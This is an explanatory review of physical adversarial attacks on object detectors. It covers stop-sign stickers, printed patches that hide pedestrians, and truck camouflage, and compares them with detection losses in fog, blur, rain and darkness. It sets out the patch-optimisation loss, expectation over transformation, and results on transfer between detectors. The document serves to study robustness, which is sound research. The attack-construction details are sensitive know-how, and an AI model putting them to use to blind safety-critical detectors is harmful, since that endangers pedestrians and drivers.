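# Physical adversarial attacks on object detectors and their relation to weather, blur and other natural degradation

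## What object detectors do, and how attacks and bad weather make them fail

An object detector is a model that takes an image and returns boxes around the objects in it, each with a class label and a confidence score. Cars use detectors to find pedestrians and road signs, and robots and surveillance cameras use them too. A physical attack is a deliberate change to the scene or to the camera's view, meant to make a detector make a mistake. Stickers on a road sign can do this, and so can an adversarial patch, which is a printed pattern optimised against a model and placed on or near an object. Natural degradation is unintended loss of image quality, such as blur or the effects of fog, rain, snow, glare, darkness or dirt.

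A physical adversarial attack or bad weather can make an object detector miss a stop sign. It is harder to say how far the two failures are connected, partly because researchers use the word "transfer" for several different claims about them. Knowing how a detector turns a photograph into bounding boxes helps separate those claims.

### One stop sign, 1,805 boxes

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, attacked a detector called YOLO v2 ("You Only Look Once"). YOLO v2 divides the image into a 19 by 19 grid and proposes five boxes for each cell, which makes 1,805 candidate boxes per image, most of them on sky or asphalt. For each box, it predicts four numbers for position and size, an objectness score (the probability that the box contains any object), and 80 class probabilities, one for each kind of object it was trained to recognize.

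A candidate's confidence is its objectness times its highest class probability. Suppose three candidates sit on the stop sign. The best has objectness 0.90 and a stop-sign probability of 0.95, so its confidence is 0.855. The other two have confidences of 0.72 and 0.24. The detector drops every candidate below a confidence threshold, which Eykholt and colleagues set at 0.1, so all three remain. Non-max suppression then removes duplicates by keeping the highest-scoring box and deleting other boxes that overlap it heavily, which leaves one box labelled "stop sign".

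Newer detectors rearrange these parts. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose default output gives at most 300 boxes and doesn't need non-max suppression to remove duplicates, because the model has been trained to favour a single box per object. An optional output gives 8,400 candidates, each with four box values and a score per class but no separate objectness score, and is followed by non-max suppression. Older two-stage models such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions and then classify them. All of these designs still use a score to decide whether a box counts as a detection.

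A detector misses a sign when no candidate on it scores above the threshold, because objectness or class probability is too low. It makes a false detection when a candidate on, for example, an empty wall scores high on both. It assigns the wrong class when objectness stays high but the class probabilities shift, so it may label the sign a parking meter, which is as bad as a miss for a car that needs to stop.

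A detector can also put a box in the wrong place. Evaluators measure placement by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and usually require at least 0.5. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) lists six error types from an earlier diagnostic toolbox: wrong class, poor placement, both at once, duplicates, boxes on background, and missed objects. It also found that errors that look like poor placement mostly come from the detector's classification component, so the apparent error type is a weak guide to which part failed.

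### Why a hiding attack has to beat every box

A hiding attack makes a detector miss a real object. To hide a stop sign, stickers have to push the score of every candidate on the sign below the threshold. If they cut the best candidate from 0.855 to 0.05 but leave the others alone, the attack fails. Non-max suppression would have deleted the candidate at 0.72 because it had a stronger neighbour, but now that candidate survives and the detector reports it as the stop sign.

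Eykholt and colleagues minimised the highest stop-sign probability over all cells and all boxes, because if the highest is below the threshold, so are the rest. This is harder when the camera moves, since the sign passes from one grid cell to another. Their early patterns stopped working once the sign left its original position in the image. They fixed this by randomly placing and rotating the sign during the optimisation.

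An appearing attack makes the detector report an object that is not there, and it needs to succeed on only one candidate box. To create a sticker for this attack, Eykholt and colleagues first raised a box's objectness above 0.2 and then raised its stop-sign probability. Once that probability passed 0.5, the product of the two scores exceeded the detection threshold of 0.1. With several copies of the sticker on a cupboard and an office wall, YOLO v2 detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. Eykholt and colleagues called these results preliminary.

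Fog can hide a sign from a detector even though no one has optimized it to do so. It reduces contrast across the whole sign, so the confidence scores of all the candidate boxes on it can fall together. If the highest score drops below the 0.1 threshold, the detector reports no sign, as it would after a successful sticker attack.

### AP, mAP and attack success rate

Most detection results are reported as average precision (AP). *TIDE* (2020), the toolbox that defines the six error types, gives the standard definition of AP as the area under the precision-recall curve at a fixed IoU threshold. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found.

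In a test set with four stop signs, a detector might return five boxes that are, from most to least confident, right, right, wrong, right and wrong. After two boxes, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. After four, both are 0.75. The detector misses the fourth sign. If precision at each recall level is taken as the best value at that level or any higher one, the area under the precision-recall curve, or AP, is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.69. If the same detector has an AP of 0.49 on pedestrians, the mean over the two classes, or mAP, is 0.59. Many papers also average over stricter requirements for box placement. For COCO, a standard dataset of everyday photographs, a copy of the evaluation code on Hugging Face uses ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

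AP uses confidence only to rank the boxes, which matters when comparing attacks with weather. If all five confidences in the example are halved, AP stays at 0.69, but a car that ignores boxes with confidence below 0.5 would now detect no stop signs. *PADetBench* (2024), a benchmark of physical attacks, raises a related concern that a large drop in confidence can leave the score unchanged. To address this, it averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which it describes as confidence thresholds. In the standard metric these are IoU thresholds, so the averaging tests how tightly the boxes fit and doesn't solve the problem.

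Attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack has its intended effect. It is less consistent than AP because studies define a trial differently. Eykholt and colleagues counted video frames, and found that YOLO v2 failed to detect a stop sign covered by a poster in 202 of 236 indoor frames (85.6%) and 156 of 215 outdoor frames (72.5%). *PADetBench* instead computes success from changes in AP and recall. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) cites a definition that requires the attack to suppress every box in the image. *DETOUR* (2026), which concerns backdoors in detectors, likewise counts an image as a success for targeted disappearance only if the detector finds no object of the target class. If a patch hides two of the three pedestrians in an image, the success rate is 67% when counted by pedestrian but zero when counted by image.

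An attack's measured success rate also depends on the IoU threshold. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) optimised a separate patch against each of eleven models and pasted it digitally onto photographs of people. One of the models was Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model that writes out a box in answer to a text prompt. The same patch succeeded against it in 20.1% of cases when a box needed an IoU of 0.5 with the person to count as a detection, and in 95.6% when it needed 0.9.

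Detectors also miss some objects that have not been attacked. The tables of Eykholt and colleagues give no figure for an ordinary stop sign filmed in the same way, so the poster may not have caused some of the misses. Measuring an attack's effect requires a matched control, which is the same object without the attack, in the same weather, light and position. Suppose a detector misses a stickered sign in 80 of 100 frames and a plain sign in 30 of the matching frames. The raw success rate is 80%, and subtracting the plain sign's miss rate leaves 50 percentage points. A third measure uses only the 70 frames in which the detector found the plain sign. If the stickers hid the sign in 52 of those, the success rate is 74%. Liang and colleagues use this last measure, with a plain grey patch as the control, to exclude misses that happen merely because a patch covers part of a person. The control matters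 even more in bad weather, because detectors miss the plain sign more often.

### Who picks the disturbance

Physical attacks differ from natural degradation in how the disturbance is selected. An attacker searches for one that raises a model's error, while weather occurs independently of the model. Mud on a stop sign is natural degradation if a passing lorry threw it there, but a physical attack if someone put it there after testing which smears make the detector fail, even though the pixels could be identical. Surveys such as *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022) define adversarial perturbations as imperceptible and non-random. Physical attacks are also non-random, but they are often in plain view. The stickers used by Eykholt and colleagues, for example, were meant to pass for graffiti.

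Two formulas express the difference. Write x for an image, y for the correct answer, h for the model and δ for a disturbance. The loss ℓ measures the error; for the stop sign, let it be 1 if the detector misses the sign and 0 if it finds it. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, give the worst case and the average case in this form:

$$
\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\ell\big(h(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]}_{\text{worst-case}}
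\qquad\qquad
\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\,\ell\big(h(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]}_{\text{average-case}}
$$

The left side is the loss from the most harmful disturbance in an allowed set Δ, found separately for each image and then averaged over images. The right side is the average loss over both images and disturbances drawn from a distribution r. If one of 100 equally likely disturbances hides the sign in an image, the detector's worst-case loss on that image is 1 and its average-case loss is 0.01.

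*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) treats corruptions such as fog and blur as tests of an image classifier's average-case robustness, and small disturbances tailored to one classifier as tests of its worst-case robustness. It writes a corruption as a function c(x) of the image x rather than as a term added to x, which suits fog better because fog does not simply add something to each pixel.

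Worst-case robustness over the set Δ implies robustness under the distribution r only if r draws from Δ. When Δ contains stickers that fit on a sign and r describes the fog on a particular coast, neither number bounds the other. For example, a detector could withstand every permitted sticker and still miss half the signs in fog.

A real sticker doesn't quite fit the left-hand formula either. There the maximum stands inside the average, so every image gets its own worst disturbance, but nobody can reprint a sticker for each frame of video. The attacker has to choose one pattern and accept its mean effect over distances, angles and light:

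$$
\sup_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(h(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]
$$

This value can never exceed the worst-case one. Hendrycks and Dietterich write their adversarial formula in this order, with one disturbance for all images. Expectation over transformation (EOT) means optimising a pattern for its average effect over many simulated viewing conditions, and most printed attacks depend on some version of it.

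### What the attacker knows

How close an attacker gets to the maximum depends on their access to the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and can calculate how changing each printed pixel would change each candidate's score. In a black-box attack, the attacker works without that knowledge. They may query the target and observe its outputs, or design the pattern on a different model and hope it also works on the target, a result called model transfer.

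Eykholt and colleagues tested this by running their stop-sign videos through Faster R-CNN, a detector they had not optimised the attack against. Outdoors, Faster R-CNN missed the poster-covered sign in 40.2% of frames, compared with 72.5% for YOLO v2, and the stickered sign in 18.9%, compared with 63.5%. The attack was considerably weaker on Faster R-CNN but still had an effect. The percentages are hard to compare because the Faster R-CNN implementation keeps only boxes with confidence above 80%, a threshold high enough that it will also miss some unaltered signs.

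### Three questions inside "does it transfer?"

The question of whether physical attacks "transfer to weather and blur" can mean three things. It may be about attack survival, which is whether a sign with adversarial stickers still fools the detector in fog, and this concerns the pattern and the camera. It may be about a common cause, which is whether stickers and fog make the detector fail through the same weakness in the model. An engineer more likely wants to know about robustness transfer, which is whether training the detector against stickers also reduces its errors in fog, or the other way round.

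The answers can differ, as this invented example shows. The table gives missed frames out of 100 for a plain and a stickered stop sign.

| Detector | Plain, clear air | Stickered, clear air | Plain, fog | Stickered, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 80 | 40 | 50 |
| Retrained on stickered signs | 3 | 15 | 41 | 44 |

The stickers made the original detector fail in 78 extra frames in clear air, but only 10 in fog. The attack has largely failed in fog, although a raw success rate of 50% could make it look half effective. Eykholt and colleagues saw something similar in their own footage, where the camera lost the fine detail of the pattern in poor light, at long range or at sharp angles, and the attack failed.

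Retraining reduces the misses on stickered signs in clear air from 80 to 15 but doesn't reduce them for the plain sign in fog, so there is no robustness transfer. The table doesn't show whether the two failures have a common cause. Suppose that examining the network showed that it relies heavily on the contrast between white letters and red paint. Stickers break up that contrast and fog reduces it, so the failures would share a cause. Retraining would then have taught the detector to cope with one family of stickers without changing its reliance on the lettering.

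The table has no data on model transfer, because both rows describe the same detector, before and after retraining. To measure transfer, researchers would have to test the same stickers on a different detector, but they would not need to film in fog.

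## How physical attacks on detectors are made and how well they work

Attackers make most printed attacks in the same way. They start with a square of random noise, paste it digitally onto photographs of the target and run the detector. They then calculate how each pixel affects the detector's scores, change the pixels slightly to lower those scores while leaving the detector itself unchanged, and repeat this many thousands of times before printing the result. In 2019, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé published a version for hiding people from detectors. Many later attacks build on it, including one that *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail.

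### The patch loss, term by term

The quantity that the attacker minimises usually has three terms:

$$
\min_{p}\ \ \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\max_k\, s_k\big(A(x,p,t)\big)\Big]}_{\text{detection}}\;+\;\alpha\,\underbrace{\mathrm{TV}(p)}_{\text{smoothness}}\;+\;\beta\,\underbrace{\mathrm{NPS}(p)}_{\text{printability}}
$$

Here p is the patch, x is a photograph and t is a viewing condition. A(x, p, t) is the photograph with the patch pasted in as it would look under that condition, and s_k is the objectness score of candidate box k. The coefficients α and β weight the last two terms.

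The detection term uses the highest objectness score because a hiding attack has to suppress every box. Thys and colleagues tried lowering the objectness score, the class score and the product of the two. Lowering objectness alone worked best, according to *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

The average over x and t is the EOT part of the loss, which is meant to keep the pattern working when the person turns or the light changes. At each step the attacker draws some photographs and viewing conditions at random and adjusts the pattern to lower the score for those. Bagley and colleagues varied rotation, size, brightness, contrast and image noise. For a T-shirt, Xu and colleagues (2020) also used a thin-plate spline, a warp that imitates wrinkles in cloth. The procedure does not optimize the pattern for conditions that the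 attacker leaves out.

TV stands for total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$
\mathrm{TV}(p)=\sum_{\text{pixels}}\sqrt{h^2+v^2}
$$

Here h is the difference in value between a pixel and its neighbour to the right, and v is the difference between it and the neighbour below. This term helps the patch work from far away, where a camera merges neighbouring printed dots into one pixel and fine detail averages out. In a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, with black as 0 and white as 1, a one-pixel checkerboard has a total variation of about 14,000 and looks plain grey from across a street. A patch with one black half and one white half has a total variation of 100 and still looks black and white from there. Eykholt and colleagues first penalised the overall size of the perturbation, which gave pixelated patterns that worked less well as the camera moved away. Switching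 to total variation extended the range of their attack.

A pattern can also be too coarse to fool a detector. Bagley and colleagues built patches from flat-coloured regions, so that the pattern would keep its structure when the image shrinks. Patches with fewer than about 1,000 regions had little effect.

The last term, the non-printability score (NPS), is included because printers can't accurately reproduce every colour on a screen. It rises as the patch's colours move away from those the printer can produce. Bagley and colleagues left the term out because they displayed their patches on a screen. They also retrained the patch of Thys and colleagues without it, and the detector's AP on patched photographs rose from 0.25 to 0.45, meaning that the attack got weaker. This is unexpected because removing a constraint should, if anything, help a purely digital attack. They compared single patches,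 so the difference may come from the particular training runs.

### Two patterns, three conditions

Much depends on the choice of viewing conditions, as an invented example shows. An attacker has two candidate patterns, and the table gives the highest score the detector still assigns to the target in each condition.

| Pattern | Clear light | Dusk | Fog | Mean of all three | Mean without fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
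| A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.075 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.275 |

The procedure selects B if the attacker trains equally on clear light, dusk and fog, but if they leave out fog, it selects A, which is nearly useless in fog. When clear light and dusk are equally common, B has the lower mean only if fog makes up more than about 27% of the training samples.

A lower mean score also doesn't guarantee a higher miss rate. With a detection threshold of 0.4, B hides the target in all three conditions and A in two. With a threshold of 0.2, A still hides it in two, but B hides it in none, even though B has the lower mean. An attacker who doesn't know the threshold can therefore train a pattern that lowers the score in every condition but never hides the target.

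### The dispute over printed signs, 2017 to 2018

In the summer of 2017 it was unclear whether printed attacks would work on detectors. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that a moving camera would make them fail. They photographed stop signs from a car window and cropped 100 of the photographs to the sign. They made three perturbed versions of each, using standard classifier attacks adapted to make a YOLO detector report nothing. They printed everything on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints were much smaller than real signs, they treated these distances as equivalent to a few metres on the road.

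The most effective method at close range adjusted each image in 20 small steps. From 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the clean prints and 29% of the perturbed ones. From 1.5 metres, it detected 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect.

The detector missed most of the clean signs too in that second comparison, so the comparison looks weak by itself. Lu and colleagues also did a count of only the signs that the detector found without the perturbation. With the perturbation, it still found 32% of these at 0.5 metres and 86% at 1.5 metres. The percentages fit 21 of 65 signs and 24 of 28, so the sample is small, but the difference is large.

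Lu and colleagues attribute the failure to scale, because a camera has a fixed resolution and a fine pattern disappears as the sign gets further away. Their perturbations against a traffic-sign classifier support this explanation. These were coarser, and one kind worked better from further away, cutting the detection rate from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. Each pattern seemed to work best at a particular distance, as one would expect, since each was fitted to a single photograph with no averaging over viewing conditions.

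Despite the title, they left open whether someone could make a pattern that works from most distances and angles. Three of the four researchers gave a first answer that December in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They reported patterns that fooled both Faster R-CNN and YOLO across whole image sequences, and physical objects that also worked, but the perturbations had to be large.

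In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues tested two attacks on a sign: a full-size poster, and a pair of rectangular stickers at the top and bottom. They started filming 30 feet (about 9 metres) from the sign and stopped when it had left the camera's view, so the distance changed during every video. YOLO v2 still missed the attacked sign in most frames. The stickers stopped working once one of them was out of view. The poster didn't have this problem, probably because some of its pattern was always visible.

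Chen and colleagues used EOT against Faster R-CNN in an attack called ShapeShifter. *Natural AE* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes three versions of it. One aimed to make the detector label a stop sign "person", another aimed for "sports ball", and the third aimed for any wrong answer.

These results are consistent with the July 2017 experiment. Patterns fitted to one view fail when the camera moves, but averaging over many views can keep them working. The averaging also made the patterns easier for people to see. Xue and colleagues tried to make them less noticeable by limiting the perturbation to changes that look like wear from rain and sun. Their signs, when printed and photographed, fooled the target detectors in up to 73% of cases indoors and 82% outdoors.

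### Hiding people and vehicles

Unlike stop signs, which are flat, rigid and identical in design, people differ in shape and clothing, and they move. Thys and colleagues' patch was a printed square on cardboard that a person holds in front of the body. Later researchers have retested it so often that it is now a standard baseline, but their results vary widely.

Three groups tested it on YOLO v2 in photographs. They counted the detector's output on the unpatched photographs as correct, so AP starts at 1. Bagley and colleagues found that it lowered AP to 0.25, while a patch of random noise lowered it only to 0.92. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, reported an AP of 0.06. Cao and colleagues measured 0.76, only slightly below the 0.82 they measured with random noise.

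Differences between the photographs probably explain much of the spread. The first two groups used INRIA, a dataset in which people tend to appear large. Cao and colleagues averaged over eight other datasets, seven of them from driving, where the images are at least 1,200 pixels wide and pedestrians are often small. A patch on a small pedestrian covers few pixels. Yan and colleagues also found that patches worked better when they were larger relative to the person. A success rate for the Thys patch therefore means little without the size of the person in the image.

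A pattern printed on clothing can cover more of the body. Cao and colleagues re-tested three wearable designs, including the T-shirt of Xu and colleagues, and YOLO v2 had an mAP of about 0.75 against each. However, they pasted the designs onto photographs as flat patches, so the test left out both the folds that make clothing hard to attack with and the main advantage of a garment, that it can show the pattern from several sides.

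Camouflage covers an object's surface with a repeating or fitted texture. Huang and colleagues designed a universal camouflage attack, which Xue and colleagues describe as one pattern for every object of a class, such as all the cars in an image. Yan and colleagues compared six methods and found this one the weakest, as it left eight detectors with mAP between 0.49 and 0.64. They tested it on photographs of people, so these scores don't measure how well it would hide a car.

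In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) placed patches on the backs and sides of trucks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their example images show misplaced boxes and false detections. They chose trucks because a flat, regular patch fits on them, which is easier than covering a curved car body.

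### What recent physical tests measured

Studies of the newest attacks report extensive digital results but much less physical testing. The table lists the physical tests from four of these studies.

| Study | Detector | Set-up | Number of trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues (2025) | YOLO v4-tiny | A4 patch on a standing person's chest; car approaches from 20 m at about 7 km/h | Number of runs not given | Longest time without a detection |
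| Bagley and colleagues (2025) | YOLO v2 | Screen on six life-size cardboard cut-outs; 2 to 9 m, up to 45° to the side and 20° up or down | Several frames per setting | Average of each frame's highest score |
| Yan and colleagues (2026) | Not named | 24 cm printed patch worn by a person; 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m, at −30°, 0° and 30° | 20 per setting, 180 in all | Attack success rate |
| Zhu and colleagues (2026) | Not named | Printed patches on people and vehicles, indoors and outdoors | Not given | Example images |

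Cao and colleagues designed their attack, P3A, in response to a problem they see with using mAP to measure an attack's success. A patch can make a detector replace one good box around a pedestrian with several poor ones, such as one on the head and one on the legs. None of these overlaps the true box enough to count as a detection, so mAP drops sharply, but the boxes would still be reason for a car to brake. Cao and colleagues therefore count a pedestrian as hidden only if no predicted box touches the pedestrian.

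For each candidate box, Cao and colleagues multiply the objectness score, the person score and the box's overlap with the pedestrian. Their training loss is the largest of these products, which they minimise. When they minimised overlap alone, it fell only to about 0.6 and the detector still found the person. They also padded half of the training images to 1,920 by 1,920 pixels, which makes people small relative to the image, as they are in driving footage.

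In the road test, YOLO v4-tiny missed the person with the P3A patch for 69 frames in a row, or 2.30 seconds. The longest run of missed frames lasted 0.40 seconds with the patch of Thys and colleagues, and 0.30 and 0.17 seconds with two other earlier patches. With a blank sheet of paper as the control, the detector found the person reliably, at a confidence above 0.9.

For a car, the length of a continuous gap in detection is a more useful measure than the share of frames missed, because a tracker can bridge scattered misses. But that length depends on the car's speed. The longest gap, 2.30 seconds, covered roughly the last 4 metres of the approach. At 50 km/h a car covers 4 metres in 0.29 seconds, or about nine frames of the same video. Because no gap lasted longer than 2.30 seconds, the detector must have found the pedestrian several times during the 8 seconds the car took to get from 20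 metres to 4. The test shows that a printed sheet can hide a person at close range, but it does not show that a car would fail to brake, since the car would have had earlier detections to act on.

Bagley and colleagues argue that researchers often show isolated successes, or report success rates over video frames that don't allow a fair comparison between patches. To address this, they displayed patches on a screen, so they could swap them without moving anything, and used a cardboard figure to keep the pose constant. They also tested a black screen and random noise as controls. Their patches lowered the detector's score more than the patch from Thys and colleagues did at most distances and angles.

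In the controls, which had no attack, the detector's score for the cut-outs fell as the camera moved back. The effect of the patches also shrank with distance. The results had large spikes that distance didn't explain, which Bagley and colleagues attribute to factors such as lighting and losses in the camera. In tests on real people, the patches failed in most cases where the person shifted or rotated the patch.

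The test by Yan and colleagues covers the shortest distances. They call 1.5 metres "far-range", a label that may suit a camera above a door but not one on a car. Their patch worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres and when the person faced the camera. They ran 20 trials per setting, so the measured success rates are imprecise. If 16 of 20 attempts succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 56% to 94%.

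Frame counts can also overstate how much independent evidence a test provides. The outdoor poster result of Eykholt and colleagues rests on 215 frames, but these came from a few seconds of video in which each frame looks much like the last, so they are closer to one trial than to 215. The five main success rates that Xue and colleagues report for attack and transfer are all whole multiples of 1/45 (82.22%, for instance, is 37 of 45), which suggests sets of 45 photographs or a small multiple of that. Zhu and colleagues report high success rates in physical tests but give no figures, so their photographs show only that the attack can work.

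These tests show that printed patterns can hide people and signs from a detector a few metres away. The tests are too small and too different from one another to give a general success rate.

### From one detector to another

An attacker rarely has the exact model used in a camera or a car, so much of the threat depends on whether an attack built on one model also works on others. In the broadest test of this, Cao and colleagues trained patches on YOLO v2 and pasted them onto people in eight datasets. They counted an image as a success if at least one pedestrian in it had no detection box touching them. The table gives the percentage of successful images, with random noise as the control.

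| Detector tested | Random noise | Thys and colleagues' patch | P3A |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 (used in training) | 16 | 22 | 71 |
| YOLO v3 | 17 | 27 | 50 |
| YOLO v3-tiny | 21 | 31 | 56 |
| YOLO v4 | 18 | 19 | 31 |
| YOLO v4-tiny | 23 | 26 | 51 |
| YOLO v5 | 22 | 25 | 36 |
| Faster R-CNN | 23 | 32 | 47 |
| SSD | 18 | 22 | 50 |

In the control column, even random noise "succeeds" in 16% to 23% of images, because a crowded street usually contains some distant pedestrian that any disturbance can hide. On YOLO v4 and YOLO v5, P3A is only 13 or 14 percentage points above random noise, compared with 55 points on the detector it was trained on. On SSD and YOLO v3, it keeps more than half of its effect. Cao and colleagues also tested the patch on three newer detectors, where it succeeded in 42% of images on RT-DETRv2, 38% on YOLOv8 and 45% on YOLO11.

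A patch's success can depend more on the detector it attacks than on the one it was trained on. Cao and colleagues trained a patch on YOLO v4 that succeeded in 26% of images on YOLO v4 and 58% on YOLO v2. A high success rate on a detector not used in training may therefore mean only that the detector is easy to fool.

Within one family of models, a patch's effect can vary with model size. Bagley and colleagues digitally tested a patch trained on YOLO v2 against five versions of YOLOv5. AP fell to 0.34 on the smallest version, compared with 0.92 with random noise, and to 0.78 on the largest, compared with 0.88.

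One common remedy is to train on several detectors at once. Zhu and colleagues trained their patch, AdvAD, on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, adjusting the weight of each model during training. SSD was the only detector in their main test not used in training. On COCO photographs, SSD's mAP was 0.52 with a plain white patch, 0.37 with the patch of Thys and colleagues, trained on YOLOv5 alone, and 0.32 with AdvAD. The second training model and AdvAD's other changes together lowered SSD's mAP by a further 0.05, a result measured on only one unseen detector.

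Yan and colleagues report much stronger transfer, but it is unclear which detectors transfer to which. The table's header labels the rows as the detectors under attack, while in the text they describe the columns that way. If the header is right, a patch trained on YOLO v2 almost blinds every other detector on INRIA. If the text is right, almost any patch blinds YOLO v2, which would fit the results of Cao and colleagues better.

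These results are all digital, and printing adds further losses. Xue and colleagues' printed signs, made against Faster R-CNN and YOLO v2, fooled SSD models in up to 78% of cases. In Eykholt and colleagues' indoor videos, the poster made for YOLO v2 worked in about 86% of frames on both YOLO v2 and Faster R-CNN, but the stickers' success rate fell from 85% on YOLO v2 to 59% on Faster R-CNN. Bagley and colleagues also ran their physical tests on unseen detectors, but left out the results because the attacks did not transfer well enough to report. If other groups do the same, published results make physical transfer look more reliable than it is.

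## How much detection degrades in fog, rain, snow and blur

Natural degradation usually changes the whole image, whereas a printed patch changes one part of it. Fog lowers contrast, blur removes fine detail, and darkness makes noise stronger relative to the light from the scene. Some of these changes destroy information about an object, and others leave it in a form that many detectors fail to use.

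### What each disturbance does to an image

Fog droplets scatter some of an object's light away from the camera and scatter daylight into it. A standard formula, known as Koschmieder's model, covers both effects:

$$
I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}
$$

J is the brightness of a point in clear air, I is the brightness the camera records, and A is the brightness of the fog. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, and it falls as the distance d or the fog density β increases.

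With β = 0.02 per metre, visibility, the distance at which contrast has dropped to 5%, is about 150 metres. At 50 metres, t is about 0.37. Suppose a stop sign has letters of brightness 0.9 on paint of brightness 0.3, and the fog has brightness 0.8. The camera records 0.84 for the letters and 0.62 for the paint. The difference between them shrinks from 0.60 to 0.22, so the sign keeps 37% of its contrast. It would keep 67% at 20 metres and 14% at 100 metres.

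In this model, fog does not move the edges of the letters. Software given the distance and the fog density could reverse the formula, though at 50 metres this would also multiply the camera's noise by 2.7. At 200 metres the sign's contrast is less than three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image, and noise can easily hide it.

Blur replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels around it. Fine patterns, such as a checkerboard of one-pixel squares, turn grey, while the edges of large shapes only soften. Defocus averages over a small disc, and motion blur averages along a line. If a sign moves sideways past the camera at 10 metres per second during an exposure of 1/50 of a second, it smears over 20 centimetres, which is wider than the strokes of its letters.

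Raindrops and snowflakes in the air hide parts of an object and leave streaks, while heavy rain or snow in the distance acts much like fog. Drops on the lens distort patches of the image, and settled snow can cover a sign completely. Glare can push pixels to the sensor's maximum value, so the camera records every point above that brightness as the same white.

In low light, the main difficulty is that photons arrive at random. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average varies by about 100, or 1%, from one exposure to the next, while one that collects 100 varies by about 10, or 10%. The camera's electronics add more noise. A longer exposure collects more light but also increases motion blur.

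### The 2019 benchmarks

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, measured the damage with synthetic corruptions, which are computed imitations of natural degradation. They took the 15 corruption types that Hendrycks and Dietterich had designed for classifiers and applied each at five severities to three detection datasets. The results are Pascal-C and COCO-C, made from everyday photographs, and Cityscapes-C, made from street scenes. The corruptions fall into four groups:

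- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

The main measure is the mean performance under corruption (mPC), which averages the detection score P over all corruptions c and severities s. Dividing it by the score on clean images gives the relative performance under corruption (rPC):

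$$
\text{mPC}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}P_{c,s},
\qquad
\text{rPC}=\frac{\text{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}
$$

On Pascal VOC, Faster R-CNN scored 0.805 on clean images and averaged 0.486 on corrupted ones, so its rPC was 0.486 / 0.805, or 60%. The table gives results on all three datasets for standard training and for training that adds a stylised copy of each image.

| Dataset | Standard: clean | Standard: mPC | Standard: rPC | With stylised copies: clean | With stylised copies: mPC | With stylised copies: rPC |
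|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 0.805 | 0.486 | 60% | 0.804 | 0.562 | 70% |
| COCO | 0.363 | 0.182 | 50% | 0.346 | 0.204 | 59% |
| Cityscapes | 0.364 | 0.122 | 33% | 0.363 | 0.172 | 47% |

Michaelis and colleagues link the low Cityscapes figure to the many small objects in its street scenes. Different metrics probably explain part of the gap between Pascal and the other two. The Pascal score requires an IoU of only 0.5, so a corruption that merely shifts the boxes lowers it less than it lowers the stricter average used for the other two.

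Stylising an image keeps its content but replaces its textures with those of a randomly chosen painting, which pushes the detector to rely on shape. Training on stylised images alone lowered the clean Pascal score to 0.680, but adding them to the ordinary images barely lowered the clean scores on Pascal and Cityscapes. Training on both raised mPC on Cityscapes by 41%, even though the training data included none of the test corruptions.

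The size of the change in pixel values poorly predicted how much detection degraded. On Pascal-C, the detector tended to do slightly better under corruptions that changed the pixels more, with a correlation of 0.45. Fog and brightness shift almost every pixel but preserve local structure, whereas impulse noise degrades detection severely while altering few pixels.

These averages don't predict how well a detector will work in bad weather, because only four of the 15 corruptions imitate weather or daylight, and mPC weights all 15 equally regardless of how often each one occurs.

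### Which corruptions still cost the most

Recent detectors keep more of their clean performance. *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025) reviews detectors that are trained on large collections of images and text and can search for objects named in a prompt. On COCO-C, Grounding DINO fell from 0.485 to 0.323, an rPC of 67%, and YOLO-World Large fell from 0.457 to 0.285, an rPC of 62%. On Cityscapes-C, Grounding DINO had a lower clean score than the 2019 Faster R-CNN (0.306 against 0.364) but a much higher score under corruption (0.211 against 0.122).

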